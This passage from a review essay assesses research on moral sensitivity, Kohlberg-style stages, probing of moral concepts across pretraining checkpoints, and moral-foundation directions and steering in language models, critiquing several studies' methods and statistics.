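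The noise may also have been too easy to ignore. The team selected vignettes with strong moral vocabulary and told GPT-5.4 to add details without changing the existing wording. In one, Anika wants to replace a family ritual for sharing the care of elderly relatives with a paid agency. The noisy version adds a ticking clock and creaking chairs, but it still ends with the question of whether respecting family structures is an obligation. Ethan's story has no such sentence. The newer models may well be better at noticing, but this test doesn't show that they would recognise the neglect. Running them on the twelve older stories would be an easy way to check.

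### Agreement on dilemmas and on context

Someone can also agree with other people about a dilemma but disagree about which changes to it matter. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 models for this kind of disagreement. In one dilemma, killing a gang's leader is the only way to save a group of hostages. One variation adds that the killing could prevent further deaths and crimes, another describes the hostages' terrified screams, and a third makes the hostages your own family. Nearly all the models became more willing to break the moral rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points.

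Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas. Family ties shifted people's judgments most (12 points), followed by emotional details (11) and consequences (8). Consequences had the largest effect on most models. A model's agreement with people on the original dilemmas did not guarantee that its judgments shifted as theirs did when the dilemmas were changed. OpenHermes, a small model, agreed with people on only 35% of the originals, but its shifts correlated with theirs at 0.52 for consequences and 0.61 for emotional details. Llama 3.1 70B agreed on 45% of the originals, with correlations of 0.17 and −0.12.

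Across all 22 models, agreement on the original dilemmas correlates modestly with agreement on the shifts, at about 0.42 for consequences, 0.47 for emotional details and 0.34 for family ties. Sauter and Schirmer's description of the two kinds of agreement as largely detached is therefore too strong, and "partially decoupled", the phrase in their appendix, fits the data better. The true correlations could be higher. With 20 dilemmas, each model's agreement on shifts has a standard error of about 0.23, while the models' scores for consequences have a standard deviation of only 0.24, so much of the apparent difference between models may be noise.

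A model may register that the hostages are family and treat this as irrelevant, as some moral philosophers would, so even a clear gap here would not show a failure to notice. When a dilemma included an explicit command, such as a military order to stand down while civilians were at risk, the variations changed people's responses a lot and models' responses hardly at all. Post-training that teaches models to follow instructions could produce this difference without affecting what they notice. The study is therefore more informative about how models weigh moral considerations than about their moral sensitivity.

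### Difficulty, distraction and format

Noticing may just be the harder task. Ruling that out would require a second model with the opposite pattern, just as it would require a second patient in a study of brain injuries. There is a hint of such a pattern in the results on the published vignettes, where GPT-4o beat lay people at identifying features but not at reaching conclusions, and Llama 3.3 did the reverse. However, a significant result for one model and a non-significant result for the other don't show that the two models differ, and the pattern did not reappear with the new stories. Raters also judged whether conclusions were clear, so Llama may have scored well because it was blunt.

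Input length can't explain the second experiment, because Ethan's story has fewer than 170 words and some of the published vignettes are nearly as long. But irrelevant material can distract a model at any length, and the distraction need not be specific to morality. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short unrelated stories before moral choices. After unpleasant stories, such as one about a foul smell, Llama 3.2 3B's average probability of following the moral rule fell by over 30% in cases with an obvious right answer. Unpleasantness probably didn't cause most of that drop, because neutral stories, such as one about getting ready for work, also lowered the probability. Effects on the larger GPT-4.1 were mostly not significant. Shaw and colleagues also cite research in which models attended to irrelevant details in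 tasks unrelated to morality.

Small amounts of irrelevant detail barely affect larger models' verdicts. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models on 2,939 personal conflicts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?". Small edits, such as adding one irrelevant sentence, changed 7.5% of verdicts, but the models disagreed with themselves on 4 to 13% of cases even without edits. How the researchers asked for a verdict mattered much more. They used three versions of the prompt, varying the order of verdict and explanation, the placement of the instructions, and whether to give instructions at all. A model's verdicts matched across all three only 36% of the time.

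Differences in format could therefore easily create a gap between noticing and judging. Kilov and colleagues scored noticing from a list of at most five items and judgment from a recommendation. A model might see the neglect in Ethan's story but fill its list with the cat, the shelter's rules and the boss's instruction. Zhu and Lazar found that small models cover far more considerations in a marking scheme than in an ordinary answer. They treat the marking scheme as a test of what a model knows and the ordinary answer as a test of whether it can organise that knowledge. This separation need not be specific to moral questions, since a model asked about a faulty car might also list more possible causes than it would mention in its advice.

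### The missing control

None of these studies compares how well models find moral facts with how well they find non-moral facts that are equally well hidden. Without that comparison, a poor score for noticing could reflect either weak moral sensitivity or a general weakness in picking out relevant information.

Researchers could make the comparison using the sixty-page audit that mentions the workers' passports. They would add a sentence saying that the supplier's licence for a patented part expires in March. Both facts matter to the company's decision and it asked about neither, but only the passports raise a moral issue. The researchers would match the two sentences for length, position, plainness of wording and required background knowledge, and check that careful human readers mention both equally often. Each sentence would appear in a one-page audit and in the full sixty pages, and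 the model would have to mention it without a hint. Afterwards, the researchers would point out the passports and ask the model whether the practice is acceptable. The numbers below are invented.

| Mentions passports, short and long audit | Mentions licence, short and long audit | Sound judgment once told about the passports | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 60% | 90%, 60% | 90% | A general skill at finding relevant facts |
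| 90%, 60% | 90%, 88% | 90% | A separate weakness in moral sensitivity |
| 90%, 60% | 90%, 88% | 60% | A wider weakness with moral questions |

The key quantity is the extra cost of clutter for moral facts:

extra cost = (moral short − moral long) − (non-moral short − non-moral long)

It is zero in the first row and 28 percentage points in the other two. The first row seems the most likely result at present, given how much neutral stories disrupted Llama 3.2 and how much machinery moral and other judgments shared in the models that Liga and colleagues examined. But both findings come from fairly small models.

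The two facts must be equally easy to notice in the short audits, or the result could depend on the scale used to measure the drop. Suppose a model mentions the passports in 90% of short audits and 60% of long ones, and the licence in 99% and 90%. The drop for the passports, the moral fact, is larger in percentage points (30 against 9) but smaller in log-odds (1.8 against 2.4), so two reasonable analyses would reach opposite conclusions.

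The test also needs harmless lookalikes, such as an agency that keeps photocopies of passports and returns the originals. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models missed moral content unless the instructions pushed them to identify more of it. They might have failed to recognise the content, or recognised it and set a high bar for mentioning it. Signal detection theory, a method for separating these possibilities, uses the rate of correct mentions (hits) and the rate of mistaken ones (false alarms):

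d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. A model with 60% hits and 5% false alarms has a d′ of 1.9. If a new instruction raises these to 85% and 20%, d′ is still 1.9. The model mentions more, but it is no better at telling a confiscated passport from a photocopied one. A real difference in moral sensitivity would appear in d′, and would remain when the researchers changed the instructions.

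Even the second row of the table would show only a single dissociation between noticing and judging. Stronger evidence would require another model that reliably mentions the passports but judges keeping them acceptable, while judging the patent licence sensibly.

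## Moral stages, model scale and training

Psychologists treat some moral capacities as separate partly because children acquire them at different ages. Developers train language models over many thousands of steps and often release them in several sizes, so researchers can ask whether moral abilities also appear in a regular order as training continues or as model size increases.

Psychologists use "stages" to mean a developmental sequence in which everyone goes through the stages in the same order, nobody skips one, and each stage builds on the one before it. Children's teeth come through in a fairly regular order, but teething is not a sequence in this sense because later teeth do not build on earlier ones.

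### Kohlberg's stages and their critics

Lawrence Kohlberg proposed the best-known sequence of moral stages. He told people about dilemmas such as Heinz's, asked what the person in each dilemma should do and why, and assigned each respondent a stage based on their reasons. The reasons in this table are invented.

| Level | Stage | What matters most | A possible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-conventional | 1 | Avoiding punishment | He would go to prison |
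| Pre-conventional | 2 | One's own needs, and favours returned | She would do the same for him |
| Conventional | 3 | Approval and good relationships | A good husband would take the drug |
| Conventional | 4 | Law and social order | Nobody is safe if people take what they want |
| Post-conventional | 5 | Rights and fair agreements | A right to life should limit property rights |
| Post-conventional | 6 | Universal principles | Anyone would have to accept this, whichever person they were |

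Some of these reasons favour stealing the drug and others oppose it. *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* points out that Kohlberg classified people's justifications and largely ignored which option they chose.

The main evidence for the sequence came from a study in which Kohlberg's team interviewed 58 American boys repeatedly over 20 years. The team reported in 1983 that the boys moved up the stages in order, with no skipping and very few reversals. In *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach*, Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999) accept that people generally develop in this direction, but argue that they use several kinds of reasoning at once and gradually rely more on the advanced ones, rather than moving from one stage to the next. They also point out that interviewers rarely found stage 5 or 6 reasoning in any country, which is a problem for a theory that defines the whole sequence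 by its highest stages.

Elliot Turiel objected that Kohlberg had conflated morality with convention. If children can already tell moral rules from conventional ones at about three, principled morality can't grow out of respect for convention in adolescence. Rest and colleagues disagree and keep Kohlberg's sequence. Kohlberg's defenders can also reply that a four-year-old who makes the distinction can't yet justify it, though this makes the theory more about justification than moral understanding.

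The cross-cultural evidence is weakest for the highest stages. John Snarey's review of 45 studies in 27 countries, described in *The Moral Development of the Child*, supported the universality of the stages only up to about stage 4. Researchers who used the method in Chinese societies found many answers they could not score, according to *The History and the Future of the Psychology of Filial Piety*. *Sociomoral Reasoning in Adults with ADHD* notes that John Gibbs later dropped the post-conventional level from his revision of the theory, partly because it was not consistent across cultures.

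Carol Gilligan argued that a scheme built around justice undervalues care for particular people, and therefore the way many women reason. The prediction that women will score lower has not held up. Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (2000) report in *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach to Morality Research* that sex explains less than 0.5% of the variance in scores on their own test of moral judgment, far less than education does. That doesn't settle whether the scheme is right to rank justice so highly.

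### The Defining Issues Test

Rest developed that test, the Defining Issues Test, as a quicker alternative to Kohlberg's interviews. The respondent reads a dilemma and 12 short considerations, rates how much each one matters, and ranks the top four. Some considerations are meaningless, to catch people who answer carelessly. The P-score measures how much weight a respondent gives to post-conventional considerations:

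P = 10 × (4a₁ + 3a₂ + 2a₃ + a₄)

Here a₁ is 1 if the top-ranked consideration belongs to stage 5 or 6 and 0 otherwise, and the same goes for the other three ranks. Suppose someone ranks a point about the right to life first (stage 5), a husband's duty second (stage 3), fair rules for owning inventions third (stage 5) and respect for the law fourth (stage 4). The score is 10 × (4 + 2) = 60. Researchers then average the scores across the dilemmas.

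Average scores are around 20 for junior high school students, 30 for senior high school students, 40 to 46 for college students and adults in general, and 53 to 63 for graduate students. Random ranking gives about 30, because a quarter to a third of the considerations are post-conventional. Junior high school students score below chance because they prefer the lower-stage reasons. A score of 30 could come from a typical senior high school student or from random ranking.

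Scores rise as people get older. Rest and colleagues cite gains over ten years both in people who went to college and in people who did not, and a review in which 755 students gained about 0.8 standard deviations between their first and last years of college. But average scores can rise without people moving through the stages in a fixed order. Hofmann, Miller and Epstein gave the test to 234 people in three age groups and found no clear evidence that the stages come in a specific order (*Stage Structure in Objective Moral Judgment*).

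Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test*, gave the test to seven models that are now obsolete. They used five of the original dilemmas and wrote four new ones that the models could not have seen in training. Each dilemma came in 48 versions, with the considerations and answer options in different orders. GPT-4 averaged 55.7, which is in the range for graduate students. GPT-3 often picked the considerations in positions 1, 3, 5 and 7 regardless of their content. Its average of 29.8 is similar to a high school student's, but that comparison doesn't account for chance.

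Model size can't explain these differences. Tanmay and colleagues list GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and two versions of ChatGPT at 175 billion parameters each, yet these models' scores ranged from 31.2 to 56.4 on the eight dilemmas that every model answered. Llama 2 Chat, with 70 billion parameters, scored 52.9. Post-training is the obvious difference between GPT-3 and the other models, but it may have raised scores just by teaching the later models to follow a long set of instructions. GPT-3 needed a shortened questionnaire because it could not handle the full one.

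### High-stage answers from thirteen models

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) used Kohlberg's own method of scoring free answers. They gave 13 models six dilemmas: Heinz, the trolley problem, an overcrowded lifeboat, a doctor deciding whether to tell the truth, stolen food and a broken promise. They asked the models to answer directly, after step-by-step reasoning, or as a moral philosopher, and collected more than 600 responses. Another language model then assigned each response a stage.

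| Stage | Model responses | Human reference figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | about 5% |
| 2 | 1% | about 10% |
| 3 | 3% | about 15% |
| 4 | 10% | about 50% |
| 5 | 55% | about 15% |
| 6 | 31% | about 5% |

86% of the responses were post-conventional, compared with about 20% for people. Every model averaged between 5.00 and 6.00. Asking for a moral philosopher's answer raised the average from 5.20 to 5.61, but the differences between the three kinds of prompt were not statistically significant.

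Model size had a small effect. Kasat and colleagues sorted the models into three size groups, and differences between the groups accounted for 5% of the variation in stage scores (η² = 0.050). This figure is uncertain because three of the models have undisclosed sizes, so their group placements are guesses. The significance test (p = 0.003) also treats the 234 scores as independent, although each model contributed 18. The rank correlation between size and average stage was 0.52, and with 13 models it would need to reach about 0.56 to be significant on the usual two-sided test. However, the scale stops at 6 and the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, already averages 5.17, which leaves little room for larger models to score higher.

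The models also reasoned at much the same stage about every dilemma, with averages ranging only from 5.28 for stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem. Kasat and colleagues rely more on an intraclass correlation above 0.90, which they take to show that the models respond in the same way to different problems. The version of the correlation they describe can't show this, because it is unaffected by any shift that all the models share. If three models reasoned at stages 3, 4 and 5 about one dilemma and at stages 4, 5 and 6 about another, the correlation would still be 1.

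They also say that a system with identical outputs for different inputs is not reasoning about those inputs. But the models' answers shared only a stage label, and two stage 5 answers can have little in common if one discusses patents and the other a patient's right to know. Kohlberg also expected people to be consistent, because he thought a stage organised someone's thinking across topics.

Across all the models, reasons and choices were fairly strongly associated (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1). In some models, especially GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, stage 5 or 6 reasons often accompanied choices that Kasat and colleagues consider more typical of stage 3 or 4. They call this "moral decoupling" and treat it as a failure of logic. If this held up, it would be a real gap between components, but Kohlberg's stages are poorly suited to detecting it. People at any stage can favour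 stealing the drug or leaving it, so it is hard to say what makes a choice low-stage. A clearer test would check whether the stated reason supports the chosen option, in both models and people.

### Learned rhetoric or moral development?

Kasat and colleagues interpret these findings as "moral ventriloquism". They hypothesize that post-training rewards talk of dignity, rights and universal principles, and that models learn to talk this way without going through the development that leads people to do so. They say that proving this would take evidence from inside the models.

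The first half of the account is plausible. The models certainly use high-stage language, and the gap between 86% and 20% is too large to be explained by the human baseline, even though that baseline is very rough. Kasat and colleagues attribute the baseline to the wider literature and to the Moral Machine experiment, which did not measure Kohlberg's stages. Measured figures differ somewhat. In *Moral judgement among university students in Ica*, a study from Peru, stage 4 accounted for 36% of students' reasoning, compared with 50% in the baseline, and stages 5 and 6 together accounted for 16%.

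Automated scoring is a more serious problem. Three judge models gave similar averages, between 5.35 and 5.47, but developers had post-trained all three to favor the same kind of language. The judges could therefore agree because they share a bias, such as giving stage 5 to any mention of rights. Kasat and colleagues did not compare the scores with those of trained human raters, and they acknowledge that Kohlberg's top stages closely resemble what post-training rewards. The dilemmas are also among the most famous in ethics. A model trained on hundreds of textbook discussions of the Heinz dilemma can reproduce a good one, regardless of how it would handle a new case.

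The study also does not show that post-training is responsible. It includes no base models, which have had only pretraining. Kasat and colleagues use a coding model, Qwen3-30B Coder, as a partial control because, they say, it had less moral post-training and scored lower than general-purpose models. But it averaged 5.33, higher than the 5.00 of Qwen3-32B, the general-purpose model closest to it in size and family.

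Comparing the two stage studies gives better support for the idea of learned rhetoric. People recognise post-conventional arguments more easily than they produce them, which is why they show more of this thinking on Rest's test than in Kohlberg's interviews. Language models may produce these arguments more easily than they recognise them. GPT-4 gave post-conventional considerations a little over half of the available weight when it chose from a list, while newer models produced post-conventional arguments 86% of the time when they wrote freely. The models, dilemmas and scores all differ, so this is only a hint. Giving both tasks to the same models would take little work. If they produced the arguments fluently but were mediocre at recognising them, the result would be hard to explain as mature moral judgment.

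There is no evidence for or against the second half of the account, that the models never developed. A small model that has finished training doesn't show what a large model was like earlier in its training. Comparing the two is like interviewing adults who went to different schools. Even if they all reason at stage 5, we can't tell how they reasoned at age ten. To find out whether a model passes through stages, researchers have to test the same model at several points during its training.

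Testing Kohlberg's sequence over the course of a model's training would be difficult but possible. An early version of a model can't answer an interview question, but it assigns a probability to any text. Researchers could write six reasons for the same choice, one per stage, match them for length and difficulty, and track which reason the model assigns the highest probability as training continues. They would need several training runs to check whether the stages always appear in the same order. To test whether stage 5 builds on stage 4, they could remove most stage 4 (law-and-order) reasoning from the training text and see whether stage 5 reasoning still appears at the same point in training.

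### Following one model through pretraining

Existing work on training history measures something simpler than stages of reasoning. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes on OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, using checkpoints (copies saved during pretraining) published by its developer, Ai2. The study used 37 checkpoints, one for every 1,000 steps from 0 to 36,000. By the last one, the model had been trained on about 76 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with about 2.2 trillion for the finished version.

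The probes had to tell apart the two sentences in matched pairs. The simplest moral pairs differed by one word, as in "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman." In the harder pairs, the moral meaning depended on context. In one, someone lies to their parents either to protect a younger brother or to humiliate him. In another, someone gives the last loaf of bread to a stranger who is either hungry or wealthy. Two further sets tested sentiment (excellent or terrible food) and grammar (normal or scrambled word order). The table gives the first checkpoint at which average accuracy across the model's 16 layers reached 70%. The word-count baseline is the accuracy of a simple classifier based only on which words a sentence contains.

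| What differs within a pair | Word-count baseline | Step at which probes reach 70% | Accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A morally loaded word | 86% | 1,000 | 96% |
| A positive or negative word | 80% | 2,000 | 98% |
| Moral meaning in context | 63% | 5,000 | 77% |
| Grammar | 59% | 6,000 | 77% |

The baseline column suggests that the probe succeeds on moral vocabulary before moral meaning because individual words reveal more of the answer in the vocabulary set. In both the moral and non-moral sets, the probe succeeds sooner when individual words reveal more. Reblitz-Richardson makes the same point and does not treat the order as evidence of moral stages.

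The date of 5,000 steps is also approximate. It is an average over four ways of dividing the sentences into training and test sets, which gave 4,000, 4,000, 7,000 and 7,000. A stricter test trained the probe on three types of context-dependent pair and tested it on a fourth type that shared almost none of their contrasting words. Accuracy started near chance, reached 67% by step 2,000 and 78% by step 5,000, and levelled off at about 82% around step 9,000. These figures don't average over layers in the same way, so the dates are not strictly comparable. Still, they suggest that the model was learning to use context soon after it learned moral words, which is closer to Rest's shifting mixture than to a staircase of separate stages.

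At the end of pretraining, the probe scored 85% on the stricter test, compared with 60% for word counts. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model derives moral meaning from context. This is probably right, but word counts are a weak baseline. They treat "protect" and "safe" as unrelated, while a language model represents such words as similar even before it processes the rest of the sentence. A probe could therefore transfer to new words by tracking how pleasant they are. The bread example is evidence against this, because the better act goes with the sadder word, "hungry". A baseline that used the model's own word representations without any context would show whether the probe's score depends on context.

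### What changes after accuracy levels off

Probes for moral words reached about 94% accuracy by step 4,000 and then barely improved. To look for later changes, Reblitz-Richardson measured how much random noise in the activations it took to make the probes fail. This amount stayed roughly flat (13.8 to 15.0) when the noise was scaled to the size of the activations, which differed across layers and checkpoints, so this measure gives no sign of continued moral development either. Without that scaling, the amount appeared to fall from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000.

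In another experiment, Reblitz-Richardson continued training three copies of the model from step 1,000, one on fables and fairy tales, one on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and one on Darwin. Moral words could be decoded about equally well from all three, with best-layer accuracies of 74%, 75% and 75%. The copy trained on repeated moral statements tolerated less noise, even after correction for scale, but its difference from the fables copy was barely distinguishable from zero. With one short run per text, the experiment can't rule out an effect of moral text, but it gives no reason to think that more of it moves a model to a later moral stage.

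The later paper, *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, follows the six moral foundations through the same checkpoints. It measures the average cosine similarity between their directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Step | Average similarity of foundation directions | Average probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 73% |
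| 2,000 | 0.31 | 87% |
| 5,000 | 0.34 | 97% |
| 36,000 | 0.29 | 96–98% |

By step 2,000, the foundations were arranged roughly as they would remain, while probe accuracy still had about 10 percentage points to rise. The paper presents this as structure settling before accuracy does. That is fair for the 3,000 steps in question, but "settling" is a generous word because the similarity kept rising until step 5,000 and then drifted down while accuracy hardly moved.

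Probes for authority reached 100% accuracy at step 1,000, those for care and fairness at step 2,000, and those for loyalty, sanctity and liberty at step 3,000. Reblitz-Richardson attributes this order to noise, although authority coming first might seem to fit Kohlberg's stages. Each probe had only 16 test sentences, and at step 1,000 the authority probe classified just two more correctly than the care probe.

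### Words before composition

None of this meets the conditions for a moral sequence. All the checkpoints come from one run of one small model, so nobody knows whether the order is fixed. No experiment has tested whether a model must learn moral vocabulary before it can learn context-dependent moral meaning. Probes also don't measure judgments, whereas children's shift from judging by outcome to judging by intent is a change in their judgments. The most likely explanation of the order is that a model learns what words suggest before it learns how they combine, whether or not the subject is moral.

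A control could test this. "He watered the parched garden" describes a sensible act and "He watered the flooded garden" a pointless one, and here too the difference lies in how the words combine. Researchers could write a few hundred such pairs, match them to the moral pairs on the word-count baseline, and run both sets through the same checkpoints. If both distinctions became readable at the same point in training, the timing would not be specific to moral meaning. If moral meaning became readable later in several separate training runs, something specific to morality would need explaining.

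## Separate directions for moral categories inside models

Moral Foundations Theory claims that its foundations are distinct concerns. To look for the same distinctions in language models, researchers find a direction for each foundation in a model's activations and measure how similar the directions are. A probe that only separates moral from neutral sentences can show that a model represents moral content, but not whether it represents the foundations separately.

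### From activations to directions

The simplest way to find a direction is to take the average activations for sentences in a category, such as descriptions of cruelty, and subtract the average for a set of comparison sentences:

d = mean(category) − mean(comparison)

Another way is to train a probe, which gives each activation a weight and predicts the category when the weighted sum passes a threshold. These weights form the direction. In both cases, researchers rescale the direction to a length of 1. They can then score a new sentence by multiplying its activations by the matching entries of the direction and adding the results.

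A direction computed as a difference of averages includes everything that differs between the two sets of sentences, including topic and tone, while a probe relies mostly on whatever separates them best. The meaning of a direction therefore depends partly on the comparison sentences.

The activations of the small model OLMo-2 1B have 2,048 dimensions. In a space with that many dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity between −0.05 and 0.05 (identical directions have a cosine of 1). A cosine of 0.2 is therefore small but very unlikely to arise by chance.

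*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* describes three patterns that foundation directions could form. If all the cosines are close to 1, the model has one direction for moral content of every kind. If they are close to 0, the foundations are as unrelated as random directions. In between, the directions are distinct but have a part in common. In the simplest version of this third pattern, the direction for foundation i is

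d_i = √c m + √(1 − c) u_i

where m is the common part, u_i is the part peculiar to that foundation, and all of these parts have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The cosine between any two foundations is then c.

### Six directions in a small model

Reblitz-Richardson found the third pattern in OLMo-2 1B, using six foundations (the usual five plus liberty). At layer 7 of 16, the cosines between the probe directions ranged from 0.19 to 0.33 and averaged 0.26. By the formula above, the common part of each unit-length direction has a length of about 0.51 and the separate part about 0.86.

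Reblitz-Richardson tested whether the moral probes have a common part only because each separates a loaded sentence from a plain one. The test used six non-moral probes built in the same way, for sentiment, formality, grammar, tense, number and topic. The average cosine similarity between these probes was 0.013, although each was perfectly accurate at its best layer. This is good evidence that the method alone does not create the common part.

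The common part may still be emotion, which Reblitz-Richardson names as the main explanation that the study leaves open. Most moral violations are upsetting, but only one of the six non-moral probes concerned emotion, so those probes could not have shown whether emotional topics have a part in common. A fairer comparison would use several kinds of upsetting event that nobody is to blame for, such as a toothache, a flooded house and a dying pet. If their directions also had cosines of about 0.26, there would be little reason to call the common part moral.

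The figure of 0.26 also depends on the method. At the model's first layer, probes gave an average cosine of 0.22 and differences of averages gave 0.41. When Reblitz-Richardson compared six non-moral concepts with a single pool of neutral sentences, instead of matched sentences for each concept, the average cosine between the concepts was 0.53, twice the figure for moral categories. Cosines from studies that use different neutral sentences are therefore not comparable.

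A check on a larger model, OLMo-2 7B, raises a more serious doubt. Reblitz-Richardson recomputed the directions from 30 published vignettes, five per foundation. The vignette directions for different foundations had an average cosine of at least 0.42 at every layer. But at layer 12, each foundation's vignette direction had a cosine of only 0.07 to 0.21 with its direction from the original sentences. Care looked more like the other foundations in the same dataset than like care in a different dataset. This contrast is probably exaggerated, because five vignettes give a noisy direction and the shared pool of neutral sentences raises the cosines within a dataset. Still, the directions seem to contain a lot of information about the sentences that produced them. A better test would check whether care in one dataset is closer to care in the other than to fairness in the other.

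Moral Foundations Theory also predicts that the foundations form two groups. Care, fairness and liberty are "individualizing" because they protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity are "binding" because they hold groups together. The Norwegian questionnaire answers showed a split of this kind. In OLMo-2 1B, the cosines between the foundations' directions at layer 7 average 0.265 within the two groups and 0.260 between them, which is hardly any difference.

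Reblitz-Richardson's significance test could not have detected the grouping at the usual 5% level. It compares the predicted split of six foundations into two groups of three with every other such split. There are only ten possible splits, so the p-value cannot be lower than 0.10. The actual p-values ranged from 0.40 to 0.80. A small grouping effect remains possible, but a strong one would probably have shown up in the cosines.

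Reblitz-Richardson also looked at dilemmas that set two foundations against each other. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. The directions for the two foundations in conflict accounted for about 12% of a dilemma's direction, compared with 4% for unrelated foundations. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the rest represents moral tension itself, but adds that much of it is probably a difference in writing style, which is the more likely explanation.

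### Fourteen models and a social-norm control

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Chenxiao Yu, Bowen Yi and colleagues studied seven larger base models and their post-trained versions, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each of the five foundations, the team used about 200 one-sentence vignettes, mostly written by GPT-5 mini. In one, a teenager laughs as a stranger fumbles with groceries. The comparison sentences described breaches of social norms. This is a stricter control than neutral text because a direction that only tracked rule-breaking would not separate the two sets.

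The team then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled with a single foundation. For every foundation in every base model, labelled posts scored higher than non-moral posts at the best layer, but the differences were modest. In the median base model, a random post labelled with authority, the easiest foundation to separate, had a 61% chance of scoring higher than a random non-moral post. For loyalty, the hardest, the chance was 56%. A useless direction would give 50%. These figures are somewhat too high because the team chose the best layer using the same posts.

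The directions clearly transfer from invented vignettes to real writing. But the paper's claim that the models encode moral concepts in a way that is "isomorphic to human judgment" goes far beyond what a 61% success rate supports.

Base models already have the directions, so post-training doesn't create them, but it does change them. Posts about care became easier to separate in Llama 3.1 8B, as did posts about sanctity in Mistral 7B, while all five foundations became harder to separate in Qwen2.5 7B. The increases are more convincing than the decreases because the team measured each change at the layer where the base model did best, and a layer chosen for its high score in one model will usually score lower in another, even if nothing important has changed.

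Some of the five foundations were more distinct than others. Loyalty and authority nearly merged in all 14 models. In 12 of them, sanctity stood apart from the rest, and fairness was closer to authority than to care. This again doesn't match the individualizing and binding groups. The two studies don't support the same alternative grouping either, since the most common pairing in Reblitz-Richardson's model was care with sanctity. The overlap between loyalty and authority seems to resemble the human pattern, because the two correlate strongly among Norwegians, but the same Norwegians hardly distinguish fairness from care.

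### What the directions are made of

Yu and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to break the directions down. These are separate networks trained to express a model's activations as the sum of a few "features" from a very large set. The team picked the features most similar to each foundation's direction, and GPT-5.1 described the texts that activated them most. Human reviewers corrected about 8% of the descriptions.

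Some features divide a foundation sensibly. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, separate care features respond to physical suffering and emotional distress. Other features look more like topics than moral concerns. The features listed under authority include one for polite, expert-sounding advice about things like household clutter and one for job titles such as assistant professor, which people can mention without any view on whether to obey professors.

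The vignettes may have encouraged this. GPT-5 mini wrote the ones about emotional harm under instructions to use strangers and to avoid authority roles, family, close friends and group rivalries. These restrictions keep the foundations from overlapping, but as a result a direction for care could partly be a direction for strangers.

### Changing answers by steering

The team next added each direction to the model's activations while the model answered a newer version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for that foundation rose steadily as they added more of the direction and fell as they subtracted it. In the 11 models the team checked, scores on a standard test of general knowledge fell by at most 2.25 percentage points.

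However, the team scored each direction only on its own foundation. A care direction that made a model agree more with every statement would also raise the care score. Showing that the directions have separate effects would require testing all 25 combinations of direction and score, and finding large changes in the score for each direction's own foundation and small changes in the others.

A further experiment partly addresses this. The team steered models away from authority and towards care, then gave them a questionnaire about general values, scored to remove any overall tendency to give high ratings. Theory predicts that the models would put more weight on other people's welfare and less on tradition and conformity, and their answers moved in the predicted direction in 64 of 84 cases. Chance would give about 42, but the cases are not independent because the outcomes overlap. Only 4 of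 14 models shifted as predicted in how they described their own politics.

### A "double dissociation" without damage

In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Eugenie Shi looked for directions that apply across moral topics. Shi wrote two kinds of question about everyday actions. Some ask whether an action is acceptable given a stated rule, and others ask whether it is acceptable considering the effects on those involved. For each kind, half of the correct answers are "acceptable" and half are "unacceptable". Shi then trained one probe to detect the framing (rule or consequence) and another to detect the correct answer. The table shows how each probe's direction correlated with the framing and with the correct answer in Qwen2.5 7B.

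| Direction | Correlation with framing | Correlation with correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Answer | 0.02 | 0.86 |

Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B gave similar results. Shi's table shows that two properties of a question can be read separately from an intact model. Shi calls this pattern a double dissociation, but in a clinical double dissociation each patient has lost an ability, and no model in the table had lost one.

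Almost any two readable properties would pass this test if the researcher varied them independently. Suppose half the questions were in French, with the same mix of correct answers in both languages. The answer would not help predict the language, so the direction found by a language probe would probably be nearly uncorrelated with the answer. This would not show that models have separate moral components for French and for permission. Shi's result does count against its main target, the idea that models place the two properties Shi studied on a single scale from strict to lenient.

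Shi removed the two directions at layer 10, the closest thing in the study to a lesion, and found almost no selective effect on the model's judgments. Shi suggests that the model stores the same information in several places, and so claims only that the directions are sufficient to change answers, not that they are necessary.

The effects of steering also overlap. On rule-based questions where "acceptable" was the correct answer, adding the framing direction raised the log-odds of that answer by 2.0, enough to turn a 20% chance into about 65%. So a direction that is uncorrelated with the correct answer can still strongly change the model's answer. The sign of this effect is uncertain, though, because a second analysis, apparently of the same model, layer and steering strength, reports a decrease of 1.1.

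Shi's test on new phrasings suggests that the framing direction mostly tracks wording. On questions built from the training templates, the probe was 100% accurate, but so was a simple classifier that counts words. On 32 questions that Shi wrote with new phrasings, the probe's accuracy fell to 59.4% (19 correct), which random guessing would match or beat about one time in five. A hand-made list of keywords scored 75.0%. The probe also failed on older questions in which both framings began with the same words, scoring 51.7%.

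The direction also did not predict whether a model would reason about rules or consequences when the question suggested neither (r = −0.06). Shi rightly describes the finding as sensitivity to a question's style and leaves open whether the models have reasoning styles of their own.

### Readable information and used information

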